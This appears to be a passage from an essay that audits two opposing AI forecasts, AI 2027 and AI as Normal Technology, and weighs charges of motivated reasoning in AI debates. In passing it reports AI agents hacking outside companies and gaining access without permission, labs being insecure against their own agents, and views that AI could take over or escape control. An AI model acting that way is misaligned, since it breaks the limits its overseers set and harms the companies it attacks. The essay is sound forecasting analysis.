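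Mounk's third target is the view that AI will have little effect on the economy, and calling that view "denial" is unfair. He explains that large gains in productivity require firms to reorganise, and that doctors and regulators have kept AI from changing medicine much even where it matches skilled doctors. An economist who expects modest growth may agree with all of this and expect the delay to last longer. Calling this "cope", as Mounk does, attributes a motive to a disagreement about timing. The same charge is also easy to make against Mounk, as one commenter did by agreeing with him about the "ostriches" and then telling him that he had believed the hype.

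To his credit, Mounk partly applies the charge to himself. He says he too finds it hard to act on what he believes about AI, and that most articles in the magazine he publishes don't mention AI.

Emily Bender, a computational linguist who co-wrote the 2021 paper that introduced the phrase "stochastic parrots", answers Rosenberg and the business professor Ethan Mollick. She writes that the word "denialism" wrongly dismisses opponents of AI as frightened, uninformed or wishful. She says they are refusing to accept a project, and that they organise against data centres, defend workers whose employers impose the technology on them, and press for laws on data and labour. She also rejects the assumptions that "AI" is one thing, that it is inevitable and that it will bring unlimited productivity.

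Her reply is strongest where it separates opposing a technology from forecasting what it will do. A union organiser who fights warehouse automation may expect the machines to work extremely well, and so isn't denying what they can do. The label also makes it easy to ignore complaints about harm that would be just as serious if AI never improved again.

Bender's reply is weaker on the forecasts themselves. Mollick had asked critics to test AI on the hardest tasks before concluding that it fails, and she says it isn't her job to test companies' products for them. That is a fair reason not to spend her time on it, but it doesn't answer Mounk's evidence about AI's abilities, and the warehouse workers need to know what the machines will be able to do. She also says that fear and wishful thinking play no part in the opposition. That is a claim about the minds of a great many people, and she has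 no more evidence for it than Rosenberg has for the reverse. She uses words such as "cheerleader" and "booster" for the other side and remarks on how much cash it has, which invites readers to discount its claims because of its motives. She can't object to Rosenberg doing the same unless she has better evidence than he does.

### What a fair accusation contains

A fair accuser names a specific source of bias and says which forecast it has distorted. "He has an agenda" is too vague, since everyone has one. The accuser also has to look for anything that might counteract the bias. Ballantyne borrows an example from the philosopher David Christensen, in which you are sure that Kirsten has won a school music contest, but the man next to you prefers Aksel. When you learn that he is Aksel's father, you reasonably give his opinion less weight. You have less reason to do this if he is also a professional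 judge trained to avoid favouring his own students.

Someone who accuses a person of motivated reasoning needs to make a prediction that would probably fail if the person were honestly mistaken. Predicting only that the person will resist unwelcome evidence isn't enough, because an honest person with a different prior may resist it in the same way.

Suppose a critic suspects that a consultancy exaggerates how quickly firms will adopt AI because it earns fees by helping them do so. If the fees are distorting its forecasts, they should be too high mainly in the industries where it has clients. If it just overestimates AI, they should be too high everywhere. The critic looks up the consultancy's old forecasts. In industries where it has clients, it predicted that 60% of firms would be using AI heavily by now, but only 45% are. In the others, it predicted 50%, and 49% are.

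This is good evidence, but selection could still explain it. The consultancy may have sought clients in industries where it was already sincerely too optimistic. To check, the critic compares its forecasts for each industry from before and after it took on its first client there. If those forecasts were about right before and rose by 15 points after, while forecasts for the other industries stayed the same, the fees are the most likely explanation.

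The critic must also apply the same test to his own side. If he writes a newsletter for people who dislike AI, he has subscribers to please, and he can compare the forecasts he published there with those he made where his readers wouldn't see them. If the published ones turn out to be 10 points too low, he should say so in the same article as his accusation.

A reader who accepts both results can subtract 15 points from the consultancy's next forecast for an industry where it has clients, and add 10 to the newsletter's. If the consultancy's forecast is now 70% and the newsletter's is 40%, the corrected figures are 55% and 50%. A manager can use these figures to help decide whether to retrain her staff.

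## A worked audit of two published AI forecasts

In April 2025, two teams published opposing accounts of AI's future twelve days apart. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario in which AI takes over the work of developing AI and becomes superintelligent during 2027. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did.

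Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, risked his shares to keep his right to criticise the company. Scott Alexander, who later argued with Pinker, rewrote the team's material in a livelier style. Readers who are already for or against Kokotajlo or Alexander can check their own judgment for bias by applying each step below to both works.

### What the two teams predicted

Kokotajlo and colleagues predicted that superhuman AI would have a larger effect over the next decade than the industrial revolution had. They wrote a concrete story about a fictional company called OpenBrain so that people could later judge its accuracy. The story has two endings, a race and a slowdown, and they recommended neither.

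In a note added in November 2025, the team explained that 2027 had been its most likely single year and that its medians were somewhat later. Many readers took 2027 to be the year the team expected, although Alexander wrote at the launch, in *Introducing AI 2027*, that Kokotajlo's median was already 2028 and suggested treating the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario".

The most likely year and the median can be far apart. Suppose a forecaster gives superhuman AI a 5% chance of arriving in 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028, 12% in 2029 and less in each later year. Her most likely year is 2027 and her median is 2029. She also thinks there is a 75% chance that superhuman AI won't arrive by the end of 2027, so if it doesn't, she will have been wrong about very little.

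Narayanan and Kapoor gave no date. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they restated their thesis as a chain of causes. A better AI system affects society only when people deploy it, which gives individuals, companies and governments many chances to shape the result. Many limits on AI's power lie outside the system, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this to hold even if AI starts to improve itself.

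They acknowledged that many readers would find the thesis "almost tautological". A claim that nearly everyone accepts rules out very little, so the thesis is hard to score. The parts that do rule something out are its prediction of slow economic effects, its claims about where the risks lie, and its rejection of a "fast takeoff", in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it in a short time.

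### What 2026 has settled

The AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo founded to write AI 2027, grades its own story. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as in the story. Other ways of averaging the same results gave 75% or 84%, so they chose one of the harsher figures. By August 2026, the team estimated that progress was 70% to 90% as fast as in the story.

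Four of the story's claims show where it did well and badly:

- **Revenue.** The story had OpenAI earning $18 billion a year by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was about $20 billion. Revenue then grew faster than in the story. By July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic together were earning $100 billion a year, according to Todd.
- **AI speeding up AI research.** In February 2026 this was the story's weakest technical forecast. By the team's own estimate, the speed-up was about 17% of what it had predicted. In November, after a new report from METR, the team calculated that the speed-up was five months ahead of the story.
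- **China.** The story has the Chinese government merging the country's AI projects by mid-2026. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the team concluded that this had not happened. It had been about right that Chinese models would trail by six months, since one measure put the gap at four.
- **Security.** By mid-2026 OpenBrain is safe from criminal hackers and disgruntled employees. The team judged that OpenAI and Anthropic weren't even secure against their own AI agents.

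The team was most wrong about how prominent AI would become in public opinion, although it now doubts that it chose a good survey to measure this. So most of the misses are about governments, companies and the public, while the better forecasts are about technology and money. Narayanan and Kapoor noticed the same pattern in a forecast Kokotajlo published in 2021. They called its technical predictions "eerily accurate" but said that those about society were mostly wrong in direction, a criticism Kokotajlo conceded. Their praise is better evidence than his team's own grades because, as opponents, they had no reason to flatter him.

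Narayanan and Kapoor made fewer claims that anyone can score. They expected slow economic effects, which has held up so far, since Todd found no large effect on GDP or employment by the autumn of 2026. But this barely favours their forecast over AI 2027, which also puts the automation of the economy after 2027.

Their essay also predicts that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams, at forecasting events such as elections. In the summer of 2026, a team of bots tied with ten professionals on Metaculus. The tie is consistent with the prediction, but the bots had been well behind a year earlier.

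The claim that risks arise when people deploy AI has held up less well. When agents hacked outside companies in the summer of 2026, their developer was still testing some of them. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that giving an agent a route to the internet counts as deployment. But then much of what AI companies do before releasing a product is also deployment, and the speed of development matters more than the thesis suggests.

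The fourth result comes from their own research. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, report that they asked AI agents to do open-ended AI research and that expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. This fits their view that AI is improving much faster on tasks with checkable answers than on open-ended ones. As with the AI Futures Project's grades, people with a stake in the result designed and ran the test themselves.

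No one can yet score the main claims in either forecast. AI 2027 doesn't predict superhuman coders until early 2027, and it places superintelligence and its two endings later. A thesis about decades of gradual change will take at least a decade to test.

### Five dates from the AI Futures Project

The AI Futures Project has revised its forecasts several times, and each revision came with reasons.

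| Published | Milestone | Forecast | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Intelligence explosion | Kokotajlo's median is 2028 | The original research |
| December 2025 | Full automation of coding | The model's date moves three to five years later | AI will speed up research less before coding is fully automated |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Kokotajlo's median moves from late 2029 to mid-2028 | Faster progress on METR's coding tasks |
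| August 2026 | Automated coder | Slightly earlier | Estimates of how much AI speeds up programmers, and revenue |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | From even odds before 2029 to likely in 2027 | METR's report on Anthropic |

The dates are for different milestones, so they don't form a single series. An automated coder is an AI that a company would keep even if that meant dismissing all its human programmers. A superhuman AI researcher is an AI that a company would prefer to the world's best human research team working without AI. The team defines each milestone and usually gives its earlier forecast for the same one, which makes it harder to avoid admitting a mistake by changing milestones.

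The December revision, in the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), is the best evidence that the team accepts unwelcome results from its analysis. The team's best-known work has 2027 in the title, so critics were bound to treat a later date as a retreat.

Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, gave four reasons for moving back toward earlier dates. Three concerned new data from METR, which measures AI by how long its tasks would take a person. The fourth was that a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had impressed Kokotajlo. He had thought that an automated coder would need to succeed at 80% of tasks that take a person three years, and he cut this to one year. This reason is looser than the others because nobody else can check how much the model should have impressed him.

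In August the team added a method based on how much AI speeds up programmers. Anthropic's employees put the speed-up at about four times, while a METR study had found only 1.04 to 1.2 times, probably an underestimate because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Kokotajlo settled on two times. He was struck that three methods then gave him almost the same date, but he had chosen the inputs to all three, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among three separate forecasters. If the methods' errors have a correlation of 0.7, the three together provide about as much evidence as 1.25 independent methods.

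### The November report

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates how much faster Anthropic was improving its models, based on 11 weeks of examining company data and interviewing staff. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) summarises the result as roughly twice the previous pace on well-defined tasks, with AI tentatively responsible for about 80% of the acceleration.

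Five days later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) concluded that AI was progressing 1.7 times as fast as it otherwise would. (2 raised to the power of 0.8 is about 1.7.) All of them now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

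So the revision followed named evidence, but that evidence is weaker than the change in the forecast suggests. Lorica notes that METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. With 1.4, the same arithmetic gives an AI-driven speed-up of 1.3 instead of 1.7. METR also discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so the forecasters had to take much of the case on trust.

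Even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive on the team, their own model had given less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times or more in November 2026. Someone who believed that 4% would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of 72 to raise it to 75%, and a report with a range of 1.1 to 2.9 can hardly be that strong. The team reasonably took the surprise mainly as a sign that its model was wrong. But one of the team's new results, a median of February 2027 for the superhuman researcher, comes from keeping only the simulations that match the 1.7 figure, so it assumes that METR's central figure is right.

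The team's simpler methods depend less on that figure. Extending the recent rate of progress in a straight line gives July or September 2027, depending on whether the team allows for uncertainty in its inputs. Extending employees' reports of how much AI helps them gives mid-2028. These results support an earlier date than the team gave in August, but they don't by themselves support a date as early as February.

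Other people also shortened their timelines. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, judged that Anthropic had already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. She works at METR but hadn't seen the unredacted report. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, collects similar reactions and replies from sceptics. One of the reactions is from the safety researcher Paul Christiano, who thinks AI could take over within six to 12 months. Most of these people were responding to the same report, so their agreement adds little evidence beyond the report itself.

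### What changed in "The missing quadrant"

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan published a statement on the same day as the AI Futures Project's November update. They call advanced AI transformative, expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, and take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research. They still expect people and organisations to set the pace of social change.

This is mostly a shift in emphasis, though someone who thought "normal" meant "minor" could take it for a retreat. The original essay already compared AI to electricity and recommended resilience, the ability to recover from harms that nobody foresaw. Kapoor and colleagues present the shift as their worldview and don't tie it to a particular result that changed their minds. The theses include no dates or probabilities, so a reader can't tell how much their expectations moved in 19 months, if at all.

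They have, however, made future testing easier by planning to repeat their experiment on open-ended research regularly with newer models. The two teams could use this to test their disagreement by each forecasting whether reviewers will accept a paper by AI agents before the end of 2027. If the AI Futures Project said 80% and Kapoor and colleagues said 25%, an acceptance would favour the AI Futures Project by about 3 to 1, and continued rejection would favour Kapoor and colleagues by almost 4 to 1.

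### A physicist reads the code

AI 2027 came with a computer model to forecast when superhuman coders would arrive. In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, a computational physicist who writes as titotal examined the code and found serious problems.

One concerns the curve for METR's time horizon, the length of task that AI can usually complete. In about 40% of simulations, each doubling of the horizon took 10% less time than the one before. The model started at 15 minutes with a doubling time of 4.5 months, so the time needed for all future doublings is

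4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months

The curve reaches infinity after 45 months wherever it starts. Another critic changed the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, and the most likely date for superhuman coders was still in 2026. The 10% assumption largely determined the answer, yet the forecasters gave it no range of uncertainty and little justification.

titotal also found that the forecasters had fitted a curve to scores on a research benchmark but set the corresponding date in the simulation by hand. And a graph that the team had shared as its prediction didn't come from the model at all.

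Lifland and Kokotajlo conceded the point about the graph, dropped one of their arguments and paid titotal a $500 bounty. They defended setting some dates by judgment, because a mechanical fit would have implied that AI could never score more than half of what known solutions to the benchmark already achieved. They also argued that the later doublings could well be easier, since someone who can manage a 100-year project may need few new skills for a 1,000-year one. Even without that assumption, they put the chance of superhuman coders by the end of 2027 above 10%.

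Both sides were partly right. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* welcomes the criticism but finds that titotal sometimes demanded too close a match with past data. titotal was right that the simulations mostly reflected the forecasters' judgment, so anyone who treated the two as separate evidence counted the same thing twice.

The forecasters' judgment that the horizon would grow faster than METR's long-run trend has been right so far. That trend, a doubling every seven months, would have taken the horizon from 15 minutes in February 2025 to about an hour by April 2026. Doubling every 4.5 months gives a little over two hours, and the curve that titotal criticised gives almost three. METR measured three hours and six minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. METR had revised its tasks in the meantime, and one model's result can't show which curve is right in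 the long run.

The faulty graph also affected the team's later grades. In February 2026, the horizon was growing 1.04 times as fast as the model's real output predicted, but only 0.66 times as fast as the graph predicted. The team published both figures.

### Can AI remove its own bottlenecks?

Narayanan and Kapoor published no code to check, so critics have to attack the causal argument in their essay. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 response, opens by suggesting that the essay is popular because people want it to be true, a wish the writer admits to having too. That wish may explain why readers shared the essay, but it isn't evidence about why Narayanan and Kapoor wrote it or whether they are right.

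A more serious criticism is that an AI system may be able to get around the limits outside it. Hospitals, regulators and offices slow down technologies that have little effect until people adopt them. An AI that can run a company, find customers or break into computers doesn't depend on adoption in the same way. A firm staffed by AI could also take business from slow competitors without persuading any of them to reorganise.

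Narayanan and Kapoor reply that a system's power over the world depends on access, which people can refuse and which better design doesn't provide. This is a good answer to the idea that intelligence alone brings control. It is weaker if companies keep granting access because it is profitable, or if agents obtain it without permission, as some did in the summer of 2026.

Kapoor and colleagues have since conceded that AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years, but they say the next step is to find out how to make the trials faster. This bears on the forecast because, if reformers can remove bottlenecks, slow change isn't guaranteed, and its pace depends partly on whether people follow that advice.

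The thesis also has a logical weakness. Its authors say it would hold even if AI began improving itself, and in 2025 they told readers that disappointment with GPT-5 was no reason to accept the thesis. Turning down convenient evidence is a sign of honesty. But if neither good nor bad models count for or against the thesis, only evidence about deployment can test it, and the authors should say how fast employment or GDP would have to change to prove them wrong.

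### Interests and commitments

The AI Futures Project is a non-profit that accepts donations, and an alarming forecast probably attracts more of them than a dull one. By the autumn of 2026 its members had also taken a public side. They had published a plan for slowing AI development and proposals for regulating it, and Kokotajlo had testified to a Senate subcommittee. Their November forecast appeared in the same post as a call for a pause. Little and Nunnari's experiment suggests that people who know which side they will argue may read new evidence less impartially.

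Wennerberg suggests that forecasters of doom have an emotional motive because they secretly enjoy imagining a glorious battle against machines. His main evidence is their calm, clinical prose and the end-of-the-world party in one of their scenarios. But careful forecasters would also write calmly. He also says he isn't judging whether their predictions are true.

Narayanan and Kapoor have commitments of the same kind. They called the essay the most influential thing either had done, renamed their newsletter after it and planned a book for 2027. Their new research organisation, STABL, has the word "bottlenecks" in its full name. If AI removed the bottlenecks in 2027, they would lose the book, the newsletter's title and the organisation's premise. Some of the colleagues and readers who followed them when the newsletter was called *AI Snake Oil* presumably liked its scepticism.

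There is little evidence that these interests shaped either forecast. The AI Futures Project didn't resist moving its dates later in 2025, as it would have if it had been protecting its forecast's title. Its dates did become earlier after it began campaigning for a slowdown, as they should have if the campaign were driving them, but METR's report came out in the same period and better explains the largest change. The team admits in the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it may have been "subconsciously biased" in choosing its inputs. The forecasters tried not to look at the results before choosing them, though Lifland saw the results of a simplified version. In 2025, he had said that his reluctance to add a prominent warning about the model's guesswork might be motivated reasoning.

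Narayanan and Kapoor have left less evidence to judge them by, because without numbers no one can measure whether their forecast has drifted toward what they want. This lack of evidence doesn't count in their favour. Readers could learn more if the two published a probability for, say, 6% GDP growth by 2032 and updated it every year.

### An outside estimate

Between April and May 2026, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel asked its members for the same kind of forecast. According to *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Here AGI means a commercially available system that outperforms a highly skilled professional at nearly all non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost. If that happens, the experts' median year is 2050 and the superforecasters' is 2047.

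The 2050 figure leaves out the 20% chance that AGI won't happen this century. The experts put a quarter of the remaining probability before the end of 2039, so they gave AGI roughly a 20% chance by then. Their median, including the chance of no AGI this century, is closer to 2057.

The comparison with 2025 covers AI's impact by 2040, not the year of AGI. Panelists rated impact on a ten-point scale where credit cards are a 7, electricity an 8 and agriculture a 9. Over nine months, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About three quarters of participants changed their ratings by less than a point.

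The two works fall on different parts of this scale. Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity as normal, while AI 2027 predicts something bigger than the industrial revolution, which presumably belongs at 9 or above. The experts gave 9 or 10 a combined chance of 35% by 2040, which leaves 65% for the normal range. Their forecasts were moving slowly toward AI 2027's view.

The panel probably underestimates how fast the technology will advance. Its members expected METR's 80% time horizon to rise from 1.5 hours to about 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, but the horizon had passed three hours before the survey closed. They also answered six months before METR's report on Anthropic. But they have no shared campaign or book to defend.

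### How much weight each deserves

The AI Futures Project deserves more weight than the panel on what AI systems will be able to do within a year or so. It also deserves more weight than Narayanan and Kapoor, who rarely forecast this. Its record suggests allowing for some delay, so if its story has a technical advance taking six months, a reader might expect eight.

Narayanan and Kapoor deserve more weight than Kokotajlo on how soon AI will change employment, medicine or economic growth. The effects have been small so far, and Kokotajlo's forecasts have been least reliable on social change. Narayanan and Kapoor's advantage shrinks for more distant years, because they haven't explained how their view would fail.

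The hardest question is whether AI will be able to do all white-collar work before 2028. The middle of the AI Futures Project's range is 50%. The panel published no figure for that date, but 3% would fit its 20% for 2039. Averaging the logarithms of the odds with equal weights gives 15%. Giving the AI Futures Project two thirds of the weight, because it had newer evidence, raises the result to 24%, and giving it one third lowers the result to 9%. All three figures should be a little lower if a deliberate slowdown is likely, since the project's forecast assumes there won't be one.

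Neither team has a track record of forecasting whether a superintelligent AI would escape human control, so accurate forecasts of revenue or adoption give little extra reason to trust either team on that question.

| Step | AI 2027 | AI as Normal Technology | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkable claims | Many, with dates and numbers | Few, with no dates | The main claims of both are still open |
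| Score by December 2026 | Good on technology and revenue, poor on China, security and public opinion | Slow economic change so far, but some risks came before release | Each team ran some of its own tests |
| Revisions | Dates moved later, then earlier, with reasons each time | Emphasis changed, by an unknown amount | METR's report is heavily redacted |
| Reasoning | The model mostly expressed its makers' judgment | The thesis survives almost any technical result | Whether AI can remove outside limits |
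| Interests | Donations, a famous date and a campaign for a slowdown | A book, a newsletter and a new organisation | Little direct evidence of distortion in either |
| Outside estimate | Far earlier than the panel | Within the panel's most likely range | The panel has been too slow and answered before November |
| Most weight on | Technical progress over the next year or so | The pace of economic and social change | Loss of control, where neither has a record |
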